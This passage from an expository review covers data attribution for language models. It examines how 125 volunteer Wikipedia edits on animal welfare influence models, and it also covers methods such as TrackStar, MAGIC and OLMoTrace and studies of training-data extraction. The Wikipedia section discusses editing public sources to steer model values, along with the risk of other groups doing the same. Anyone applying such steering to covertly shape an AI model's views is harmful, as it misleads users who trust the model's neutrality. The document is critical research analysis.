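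To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers would need to pretrain otherwise identical models on politically different corpora, then post-train them in the same way. None of these studies did this. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on values in general, using reward models, which score responses during post-training and are usually built from existing language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built from Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest, while one built from Llama with the same preference data scored "Freedom" highest. The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already differed in the same way, and the difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. Pretraining can therefore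 leave differences that later training does not remove, but Gemma and Llama differ in more than their training text, so the experiment cannot trace those differences to particular sources.

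## Measuring the influence of 125 Wikipedia edits on animal welfare

The experiments on political leaning changed whole collections of text, so they cannot show what a single article contributed. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) tried to measure the influence of a much smaller change, 125 edits that a volunteer group made to Wikipedia.

The group, the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, adds sourced material on animal welfare to existing articles. Its edits cover 115 pages, including those on McDonald's, the former US senator Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank, according to *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong. One edit records a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from battery cages and a campaign group's complaint about slow progress.

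The researchers used 80 questions and search phrases about animal welfare, such as "What is Aldi's animal welfare policy?" They also used 90 control questions about the same companies, people and institutions, such as how many stores Aldi has. If the edits mattered only because they mention Aldi, they should influence both sets.

### What would change without a document

The direct test would be an ablation of each edit, but chance differences between runs would probably hide the effect of one document. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the change from a single trained model:

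rise in loss on q after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is a training document, q is the question with its answer, and n is the number of training documents.
- L is the loss, and ∇L(z) is its gradient on the document: a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss on z would rise if that weight increased slightly. ∇L(q) is the same list for the question.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives. It describes how sharply the average training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
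- The ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added, once H⁻¹ has adjusted the document's list.

At the end of training, the gradients of the documents' losses sum to zero. Removing one document shifts the weights to a point where the remaining gradients sum to zero. The Hessian and the removed document's gradient give an estimate of that shift, and the question's gradient converts it into a change in the loss on the question. A positive change means that the loss rises without the document, so the document helped the model.

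In a made-up example, a model has two weights and 1,000 training documents. Nearly every document depends on the first weight, but few depend on the second, so the Hessian has 10 for the first weight, 1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. A question about a supermarket's egg policy has the gradient (3, 1).

| | Section on the egg pledge | Section on store locations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
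| Score without the Hessian | 3×1 + 1×2 = 5 | 3×2 + 1×0 = 6 |
| Score with the Hessian | 3×1/10 + 1×2/1 = 2.3 | 3×2/10 + 1×0/1 = 0.6 |
| Predicted rise in loss after removal | 0.0023 | 0.0006 |

Removing the section on the egg pledge would lower the probability of the right answer more than removing the section on store locations. If that probability were 20%, it would fall to about 19.95% without the egg pledge section. The store locations section appears more influential when the Hessian is left out, but it affects the question only through the first weight, which the other documents strongly constrain.

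The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a loss with only one minimum. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of retraining. Language models don't meet these assumptions, and a full Hessian for a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour.

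### What TrackStar and MAGIC calculate

Brazilek and colleagues ran two newer methods, TrackStar and MAGIC, using the open-source software that Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bergson*.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which simplifies the influence formula enough to search an entire pretraining corpus. For each document, TrackStar computes the gradient, divides each entry by its typical size and compresses the result to a vector of 65,536 numbers. It then applies an approximate Hessian that also reduces the weight of whatever the questions have in common, such as their phrasing. Finally, it scales every vector to length 1, so that long passages don't dominate, and takes the dot product of the document's vector and the question's, which gives their cosine similarity.

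Because of this scaling, a TrackStar score can rank documents but does not predict how much the loss would change. The calculation also works for documents the model has never trained on.

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced in *MAGIC*, follows the training run itself. Each document has a multiplier that scales its effect on training, where 1 means normal use and 0 means removal. Starting from the final loss on a question, the program works backwards through every training step to find how that loss would respond to a small change in each multiplier. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the resulting list of responses the metagradient. If m is a document's entry in it, then

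loss without the document ≈ actual loss − m

An entry of −0.003 means that removing the document should raise the loss by 0.003. Researchers predict the effect of removing several documents by adding up their entries.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions on a fine-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion weights by removing random sets of 1% of the training examples and retraining. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, while two older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate when they removed more of the data, because it estimates the effect of a large change by extending a straight line from the effect of a very small one. Each measurement takes three to five times as much compute as the training run, which is practical for a short fine-tuning run but not for pretraining a commercial model.

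### Results for the edits

For TrackStar, Brazilek and colleagues paired edited sections with other sections of the same articles, such as a company's history, which gave 36 pairs from 31 pages. They used Llama 3.1 8B to score all 72 sections against each question. If the edited sections were no more connected to a question than the other sections, they would make up about half of the top results.

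| Edited sections' share of | Welfare questions | Control questions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| Top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% |

Very few of the 72 sections were about any one company, so most of the top five sections for a question usually had to be about companies other than the one in the question. The result therefore mainly shows that text about animal welfare has gradients similar to those of questions about animal welfare. It is not evidence that Llama learned anything from the edits, since TrackStar would give the same text the same scores even if Llama had never been trained on it.

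MAGIC gives better evidence of causation because it measures the effects of documents in an actual training run. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B for 59 steps on 118 edited sections and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They did this five times, with the documents in a different order each time. In every run, the ten most influential documents for the welfare questions were all edits. For the control questions, four to six of the top ten were edits, about as many as expected by chance.

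According to MAGIC, removing an average edit would raise the loss on welfare questions by 0.003 to 0.004 more than removing an average control passage. On the control questions, the difference was at most 0.0006, but it was statistically significant in four of the five runs. The paper's claim that the edits had no effect on unrelated questions is therefore slightly too strong.

The researchers checked MAGIC by leaving out five sets of documents in each run. MAGIC correctly predicted the order of the five results in all ten checks, one for each combination of training order and question set. The reported p-value of less than 10⁻²³ per check is a mistake, because a random order of five results would be correct one time in 120. Ten correct predictions are still convincing evidence that MAGIC worked in this small experiment.

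However, the random Wikipedia passages were an easy comparison, because almost any text about companies' treatment of animals would probably have beaten them on welfare questions. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need welfare text by other writers to separate the effect of the group's framing from the effect of the subject. The example questions in the paper also have no answers, so the loss may measure how well the model predicts the words of a question rather than the answer to it.

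In a third test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the edits and another on the random passages, then measured each copy's perplexity on both sets of text.

| Model | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Training on the edits lowered perplexity on welfare text by 29%. The paper's headline figure of 32% is relative to the model trained on random passages, which had become slightly worse at predicting welfare text. The abstract describes the welfare text as "held-out", but the methods section describes testing the models on the same two sets of text used to train them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from memorising particular sentences.

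Perplexity also does not measure stance. A model may predict welfare text better because it has learned vocabulary and company names, without its answers becoming more sympathetic to animals. Training on the poultry industry's replies to its critics might also lower perplexity on welfare text. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot tells its users.

The edits that most help a model predict text about animal welfare may not be the ones that most change its judgements. The edits that MAGIC most often ranked highly contained concrete details, such as dated pledges and named critics, while scorecard ratings and brief statements of politicians' positions tended to rank lower. But *Assert, don't describe* (2026), which tested how training text changes a model's reasoning about animal welfare, found that evaluative, moralised text had a stronger effect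 than concrete description.

### Whether commercial models are already affected

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the edits have already shaped how the leading commercial models handle animal welfare. They reason that these models trained on Wikipedia and that the effect survives in a much larger corpus. In their example, a commercial model trains on 15 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as their small model. They assume that developers give Wikipedia three times its normal weight and train on it three times, which offsets the larger corpus by a factor of nine and leaves the edits diluted about 1.7 times. Overall, they estimate a dilution of two to five times.

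This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it compares the wrong quantities. The measured effects came from fine-tuning, where edits made up half of the documents and were among the last text the model trained on. If each edited section has 300 tokens and a commercial model trains on it nine times, the 118 sections would supply about 320,000 of the 15 trillion training tokens, or one in 47 million. That share is more than 20 million times smaller than in the experiment. The effect need not shrink in proportion, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it would shrink only two to five times.

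The factor of nine is also doubtful. Developers usually give a source extra weight by training on it more often, so multiplying the weight by the number of passes can count the same repetition twice. Some models, such as OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, were pretrained without this extra repetition.

The researchers also argue that news reports and press releases reinforce the edits by stating the same facts. This repetition makes a model more likely to learn the facts, but makes the edits less likely to be necessary for learning them, as with Lake Baikal's depth. A fact that appears only in an edit may be too rare for a model to learn, as Gu and colleagues found for some invented biographies. A developer may also have copied an article before the volunteers edited it.

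The edits might still have affected some answers, most plausibly on subjects that few other pages cover. A better test would continue pretraining two copies of a model on a large, ordinary mixture of text and then compare their answers. One copy's mixture would include the 115 articles as they were before the edits, and the other's would include the edited versions. Even if the edits had no effect on a model's weights, a chatbot that retrieves an edited article could repeat the new material.

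### Editing Wikipedia to change models

Brazilek and colleagues disclose affiliations with animal welfare research organisations, and the paper lists Gnauck as a member of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. They also state in their disclosure that the group's edits follow Wikipedia's policies and that the paper does not advocate any particular content. They present Wikipedia editing as a cheap way for advocates to influence AI, and suggest that several hundred well-placed edits would have a larger effect.

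In the comments on LessWrong, one reader objected that the plan conflicts with Wikipedia's purpose, which is to describe subjects neutrally and not to serve as a propaganda tool. Another warned that recruiting people to influence decisions on the site would break its rule against "meatpuppetry". Someone replied on behalf of the project that the volunteers cite reliable sources and follow all the rules. Another commenter argued that the meatpuppetry rule is about bringing in supporters to win a dispute, and does not stop anyone from inviting new editors to a constructive project.

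The defence of the edits is stronger on recruitment than on neutrality. An accurate, well-sourced article can still give one subject too much space, and Brazilek and colleagues write that the volunteers deliberately emphasise animal welfare. A defender of the edits pointed out that leaving out documented abuse can also make an article unbalanced. If the method works, it will also work for groups with other aims. Brazilek and colleagues note that companies already edit Wikipedia to protect their reputations and that state-backed groups have taken over entire language editions.

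### Influential documents that do not state the fact

A document's influence score is a poor guide to what the document says. Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million web passages, then used 5,415 facts to compare TrackStar with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. They checked whether each method's top ten passages for a fact included one that stated it. To measure influence, they gave the trained model one extra training step on a passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

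| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had over twice the effect. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%.

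Some of the influential passages supplied a clue. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Others probably strengthened a general association. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. A few seemed irrelevant, such as a podcast description that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded. TrackStar found more passages that stated the fact when models were larger and trained for longer, but a large gap remained.

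The extra training step shows what text would change the finished model, which may not be the text it learned the fact from. If the model has already learned a sentence well, training on another copy will have little effect, even if the sentence was essential earlier in training. Among the Wikipedia edits, a section that contains the answer to the question may therefore score low while sections without it score high.

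### Recent tests of accuracy

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attribution methods could find the true source of a fact. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. TrackStar found less than 35% of these documents. Another method, TRAK, found about 90% when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when it appeared in 50. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

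One cause was that the methods averaged over whole documents, although only a few tokens expressed the fact. Another was the loss, which puts a factor of 1 − p in the gradient of a token that the model gives probability p. At a probability of 99%, this factor shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of its size, so a fact to which the model assigns high probability nearly disappears from the score. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens improved TrackStar's results by 35 percentage points. Yu and colleagues advise caution when using existing methods in practice. A welfare pledge reported by many news sites is the kind of repeated fact that the standard methods handled badly.

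*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) presents DABGO, a method for estimating which training passages most influenced a sentence a model has written. It trains one copy of the model towards the sentence and another away from it. DABGO ranks as most influential the passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. The researchers tested it on a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. One training step on DABGO's top ten passages changed the probability of the sentence by 78% on average, compared with 57% for passages found by keyword search and 9% for both TrackStar's passages and random ones.

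They also retrained a small model on literary text, leaving out the passages that each method ranked highest. Removing DABGO's top-ranked passages raised the loss most. Retraining gives stronger evidence than a single extra training step, but this test covered only four generated sentences. They ran TrackStar without its usual adjustment for features that the questions share, so the comparison may understate TrackStar's accuracy.

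In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined methods that follow the training run, as MAGIC does, but with more approximations. Many of these methods assume a simpler rule for updating the weights than developers use. Correcting this roughly doubled the rank correlation between estimated and true effects for Llama 3.2 1B, the model in the MAGIC experiment on the edits. The corrected correlation still ranged from 0.28 to 0.67, and was lower when each training step changed the weights more. Errors also built up over longer training runs.

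Other work tests whether a high influence score helps predict the effect of changing the data. *Under the Influence* (2026) trained models with and without examples of a target property, to confirm that the models had learned it from those examples. The documents with the highest scores were relevant on average but did not always have the property. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of removing documents or changing their weight. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%, while suppressing particular tokens during training cut it to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

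Researchers have also begun to apply attribution to large groups of documents. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sorted Olmo 3's training corpus into groups and used TrackStar to estimate which ones supported social reasoning. They then made the model unlearn selected groups and compared the results with those of unlearning random documents on the same topics. Averaging over a group may cancel some of the errors in individual scores, but it can also hide documents with opposite effects.

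## Matching OLMo's answers to its training text word for word

A document can have a high influence score without stating the fact in question. Searching the training text for the words of the answer is a more direct way to look for a source. OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's open models. It highlights passages of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows documents that contain them (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

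For the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training. The mid-training figures leave out sources that also appear in the pretraining data.

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

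### Searching trillions of tokens in seconds

Reading the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses a search engine called infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Infini-gram*. It relies on a sorted index called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to the end. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the example of "banana", which has six suffixes. In alphabetical order, they are:

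a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

Any string that occurs in "banana" is the beginning of at least one suffix, and sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with it side by side. Two suffixes, "ana" and "anana", begin with "an", so "an" occurs twice. A training corpus has one suffix for each token, and the index stores only each suffix's starting position.

To look up a phrase, the program goes to the middle of the sorted list, checks whether the phrase belongs in the half before or after that point, and repeats this with that half. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

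A search can be useful even if the phrase is missing from the text. "Nab" does not occur in "banana", but it would sort between "na" and "nana". At least one of the two neighbours always starts with the longest beginning of the search term that occurs in the text, which here is "na". OLMoTrace can therefore find the longest match starting at any position in an answer by searching once for everything from that position to the end.

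The index takes up seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for this corpus. In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

### Tracing one sentence

Suppose a model writes, "Baikal is the deepest lake in the world and freezes every winter," and each word is one token.

OLMoTrace first finds the longest match that starts at each word. A match must stay within one sentence and contain only whole words. Starting at "is", the longest match is "is the deepest lake in the world". Starting at "the", the longest is "the deepest lake in the world", which the program discards because the previous match contains it, leaving four matches.

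| Match | Invented source | Product of word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Baikal is the deepest lake | Travel page: "Baikal is the deepest lake on Earth" | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| is the deepest lake in the world | Quiz: "Which is the deepest lake in the world?" | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| and freezes every winter | Forum post: "My pond is shallow and freezes every winter" | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| in the world and | Advert: "The best coffee in the world and the cheapest" | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

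The program then keeps the rarest matches. It estimates a match's rarity by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. If "Baikal" is one word in 5 million, "is" one in 100, "the" one in 20, "deepest" one in 500,000 and "lake" one in 10,000, the product for the first match is 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The number of matches kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up, so the program keeps one for this 12-word sentence and 23 for a 458-token answer. Here it keeps the first match, although it is two words shorter than the second, because "Baikal" is so rare. When Liu, Blanton and colleagues chose matches by length instead, the documents were less relevant.

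OLMoTrace next retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing ten at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches into one highlight. If it had kept the first two matches here, the highlight would cover "Baikal is the deepest lake in the world", a phrase that none of the invented sources contains. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025), which announced the tool, warns users that this can happen.

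Finally, the program uses BM25, a keyword formula, to rank the documents by how well they match the whole question and answer. It colours each highlight to show how relevant its best document is.

### What the matches reveal

Some matches help users check an answer or help developers trace an error. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and users could open the original web page to judge its reliability. The 13-billion-parameter model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in post-training examples, and the developers removed such dates from the larger model's post-training data.

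Other matches are stock phrases. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025), a software developer, describes testing the tool by asking Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. The model wrongly said that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. One phrase the tool highlighted, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", came from a page about somebody else. None of the documents he saw were related to him.

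Liu, Blanton and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of OLMoTrace's documents, after finding that its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. It rated 63% of the first-listed documents as relevant, and 55% of the top five. *InfiniSearch* (2026) describes a tool that searches OLMo 2's training data without requiring an exact match. When its developers ranked both tools' documents by relevance, OLMoTrace's best document for a query came 85th on average. They used InfiniSearch's ranking method, which may have favoured the documents InfiniSearch found.

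Liu, Blanton and colleagues do not report what share of a typical answer matches the training data, how long the matches are or which training stages they come from. Their examples include matches from both pretraining and post-training. Counting the displayed documents by stage would be misleading, because post-training supplies only about one training token in 2,900. If a phrase is common on the web, ten randomly chosen documents will rarely include a post-training example, even if post-training taught the model to use the phrase.

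### How much existing text chatbots reproduce

Short matches are normal even in new writing. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written documents with the Pile's training text, after removing documents that overlapped heavily. At a typical point in a document, the previous six tokens also appeared in the same order somewhere in the Pile.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured longer matches in answers from commercial and open chatbots. They gave the models 3,696 ordinary writing tasks and searched 10 terabytes of web text for strings from the answers that were at least 50 characters long, or about nine words. Matching strings made up 7% to 15% of the output on average, depending on the model. The share was over 27% for encyclopedia-style articles and much lower for fiction. Real conversations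 with older chatbots gave similar results. About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

People writing stories and explanations for the same prompts copied less than the models did, and the typical human text contained no 50-character match. Film reviews were an exception, because a few reviewers had plagiarised heavily. Models also reproduced almost twice as much text in news articles about events before their training cutoff as in articles about later events. This suggests memorisation accounts for a good part of the overlap, since stock journalistic phrases would appear in both.

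The study used the web text in place of training data that the companies do not disclose, so it could have missed matches with newer or private sources. A related measure, the QUIP-Score, compares an answer with one chosen source, such as Wikipedia.

### Ordinary prompts and extraction prompts

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched models' training data. Their framework, PropMe, compares how much training text a model copies in response to ordinary prompts with how much it copies when researchers try to extract it. They wrote SimpleTrace, a faster version of OLMoTrace's matching procedure, to check outputs in bulk.

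They tested three base models:

- Comma, a 7-billion-weight model trained on the Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed English text;
- DFM Decoder, made by continuing Comma's pretraining on a mixture of two thirds Danish text and one third Common Pile;
- OLMo 3, with 32 billion weights, trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

For the extraction test, each model received the first 50 tokens of a training document. The ordinary prompts were either everyday sentences written by volunteers or sentences from unseen sources similar to the training data. The researchers removed any sentence that occurred in the training data, including 826 of the 2,000 everyday English sentences for OLMo 3. They also had the models write with no prompt. Each test produced 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens.

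When the prompts were ordinary sentences, the longest match in an output averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 in the extraction test. The gap was wider for matches of at least 50 tokens, which are much less likely to occur by chance.

| Prompt | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| Start of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
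| None | 1.9–41.4% |

The ranges cover four combinations of model and corpus, because the researchers checked DFM Decoder against both its Danish and its English data. To compare ordinary use with extraction, they calculated

propensity = ordinary rate / (ordinary rate + extraction rate)

A score of 0.5 means the model copies equally often in both cases. For 50-token matches, ordinary sentences scored between 0.035 and 0.22. OLMo 3 with no prompt scored 0.82, because 41.4% of its outputs contained a long match, compared with 9.0% in the extraction test.

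Most of the long matches that the models produced without a prompt were boilerplate. Comma often wrote software licences and code, OLMo 3 wrote coding exercises, and DFM Decoder wrote formulaic notices from old Danish newspapers. A base model with no prompt has no subject to write about, so it may reproduce text that appeared many times in its training data. But repetition does not fully explain the matches, because Comma still produced more of them without a prompt than in the extraction test when the researchers counted only passages that occurred once in its training data.

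*Mimir* (2026) audited a smaller model and also found little copying in response to ordinary prompts. Outputs from 1,000 such prompts shared 50 or more tokens with only two of 141 million training documents, while outputs from 2,000 extraction prompts matched 847. These studies are the best evidence on copying from known training data, but Barmina and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to post-trained chatbots. Post-training could make a model copy more or less.

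### What a match cannot show

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of an answer, or as evidence for it. A model can also reproduce short passages that it never trained on. Barmina and colleagues cite a test in which OLMo 2 reproduced the next 10 tokens of passages from outside its training data about a quarter as often as it did for training passages. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.02% for outside passages and 0.74% for training passages, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

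Even a long match may not identify the document that influenced the answer. In the extraction test, the models reproduced the next 50 tokens of the document they had been given in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, so most of the long matches came from other documents. Long passages also tended to have many copies, with a median of 18 to 71 in OLMo 3's data, depending on the type of prompt. If an encyclopedia sentence about Baikal appears on 50 websites, OLMoTrace shows ten of them at random and may leave out Wikipedia.

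Word-for-word search also misses paraphrases and translations. An answer that gives Baikal's depth as "just over a mile" may reflect an article that says "1,642 metres", but the two phrases share no words. Conversely, the search would match an answer that says "Baikal is the deepest lake" to a page that says "it is a myth that Baikal is the deepest lake", even though the page contradicts the answer.

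### Finding a source without shared wording

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested whether a program could find the document that supports an answer even when the wording differs. To know the true sources, the researchers had language models write FakeWiki, an encyclopedia of 3,537 articles about invented people, places, events and ideas, and then continued pretraining nine open models on it.

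Each article came with five questions that it answered. The models did not train on these questions, so a correct answer had to come from the FakeWiki text or from a guess. The researchers also wrote paraphrases of each article, which counted as correct sources. They wrote "anti-documents" too, which kept the article's subject and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. A program that looked only for similar text would tend to choose the anti-documents.

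Their main method, ScoringModel, is a small neural network that turns an answer and a document into lists of numbers and scores how well they fit together. Its inputs include the language model's internal activations as well as ordinary measures of meaning. For each answer, training minimises

loss = −log [ e^s(correct) / (e^s(correct) + sum of e^s(wrong)) ]

Here s is a document's score, and the sum covers a selection of wrong documents, including anti-documents. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct document, so the loss has the same form as in language model training. The researchers trained the network on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

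They measured success with Recall@10, the percentage of answers for which a correct source appeared among the ten highest-ranked documents. They asked the questions plainly and in four altered forms. For each model and form of question, they compared ScoringModel with whichever of 11 text-search methods performed best.

| Form of question | Best text search | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
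| Key words replaced by code words | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The rise from 37.3 to 52.2 is substantial, especially since no single text-search method was best throughout. But ScoringModel was trained on thousands of answers with known sources, which nobody has for an ordinary pretraining corpus. It also ranked a collection of thousands of documents, whereas OLMoTrace searches billions. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier note that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, not proof that it caused the answer. Because the models were trained on both articles and paraphrases, the test could not show which version they had learned a fact from.

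Another approach is to build models whose answers are easier to trace. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that make each prediction from a small number of learned patterns called prototypes. Training keeps each prototype close to a group of similar passages in the training data, so researchers can see which prototypes contributed to a predicted word and look up the passages behind them. This made tracing about 500 times faster than gradient-based methods that used the same amount of memory. The models had up to 1.6 billion weights, and their average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of comparable ordinary models. The prototypes leave part of each prediction unexplained, and each prototype represents a group of passages, so the method does not necessarily identify a single source.

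## Further training on Wikipedia and training models to quote it

Researchers can study a source's influence by training a pretrained model further on it and seeing how the model's answers change. They have most often used Wikipedia. More training on its ordinary text has helped little or not at all, but changing how the model trains on it has made a large difference.

### Two early experiments

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, fine-tuned T5, a Google model that learns by filling in missing pieces of text, to answer questions without consulting documents. They tried to improve its scores with extra pretraining on English Wikipedia, but this had "virtually no effect", even though the answers to many of the questions came from Wikipedia. T5's web corpus already contained many Wikipedia articles, so the model had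 probably learned most of what it could from them in that form. Pretraining T5 on Wikipedia alone gave much worse results, which they attributed to overfitting on a small corpus.

A technique called salient span masking did help. T5's usual training hides 15% of tokens at random. In the sentence "Lake Baikal, in Siberia, has a maximum depth of 1,642 metres", it often hides words like "has" or "of", which the model can restore from grammar. It hides any particular token, such as "Siberia", only about once in seven passes. Salient span masking uses only sentences that contain a name or a date and always hides one of those, so nearly every example tests the model's knowledge of a fact.

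After 100,000 steps of this training, the score of a T5 model with about 11 billion weights rose from 42.9 to 51.9 on TriviaQA and from 32.8 to 35.2 on Natural Questions. Training on the same sentences with random masking brought no significant improvement, so the choice of sentences does not explain the gain. The technique hides only names and dates, not other facts such as Baikal's depth. Quiz questions often ask for names and dates, so part of the gain may come from practice at giving that kind of answer.

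Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, got a similar result with a 1.3-billion-weight model that continues a given text. They measured what percentage of the named entities (such as people and places) in its continuations did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. It was 42.1% before any extra training and 42.7% after training on plain Wikipedia text.

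Training programs cut long documents into chunks, and a chunk may not show who a pronoun refers to. For example, Wikipedia's article on Barack Obama contains a sentence that begins "He previously served as a U.S. senator". Lee and colleagues therefore put the article's title in front of every sentence. They also tried ignoring the loss on the first half of each sentence, because errors usually occur later in a sentence.

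| Extra training on Wikipedia | Entities not in the article | Continuations supported by a Wikipedia sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 10.1% |
| Plain text | 42.7% | 7.1% |
| Title before each sentence | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Title, with loss on second halves only | 23.6% | 17.4% |

Adding the title removed about a third of the entity errors, but the share of supported continuations stayed below its original level until the researchers changed the loss as well. A model can name the right people and still be wrong about what they did. Both measures also use Wikipedia as the standard, so a true detail that the article leaves out counts against the model.

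These changes worked without adding new facts. In Gu and colleagues' formula for when a model learns a source's facts, masking names and dates raises p, the share of the source's training tokens that depend on a given fact. Adding the title ties each fact to its subject. But most facts still appear in only one wording, so the model may learn to complete that sentence without being able to answer a question such as "How deep is Lake Baikal?"

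### Active Reading and WikiExpert

One remedy is to restate each fact in many ways. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) introduces Active Reading, in which a language model first proposes ways to study a particular article, such as putting its events on a timeline, writing quiz questions or drawing analogies. The model then applies each of these to the article separately, producing new texts to train on. In a second version, the prompt also describes the coming test, and the model generates likely questions before it proposes ways to study.

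The researchers tested this on 3,449 difficult questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, choosing those with a Wikipedia article as a reference. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on text made from those articles, which make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. Each method of rewriting produced about 4 billion words.

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| The articles themselves, repeated | 15.9% |
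| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% |
| Active Reading with the test described | 66.3% |
| No extra training, but the article in the prompt | 65.9% |

All the extra training used the same articles, so the differences come from how they were rewritten. The best result matched that of the model without that training but with the article in its prompt. That baseline understates how well retrieval can work, though, because a larger, post-trained Llama model scored 90.6% with the article in its prompt.

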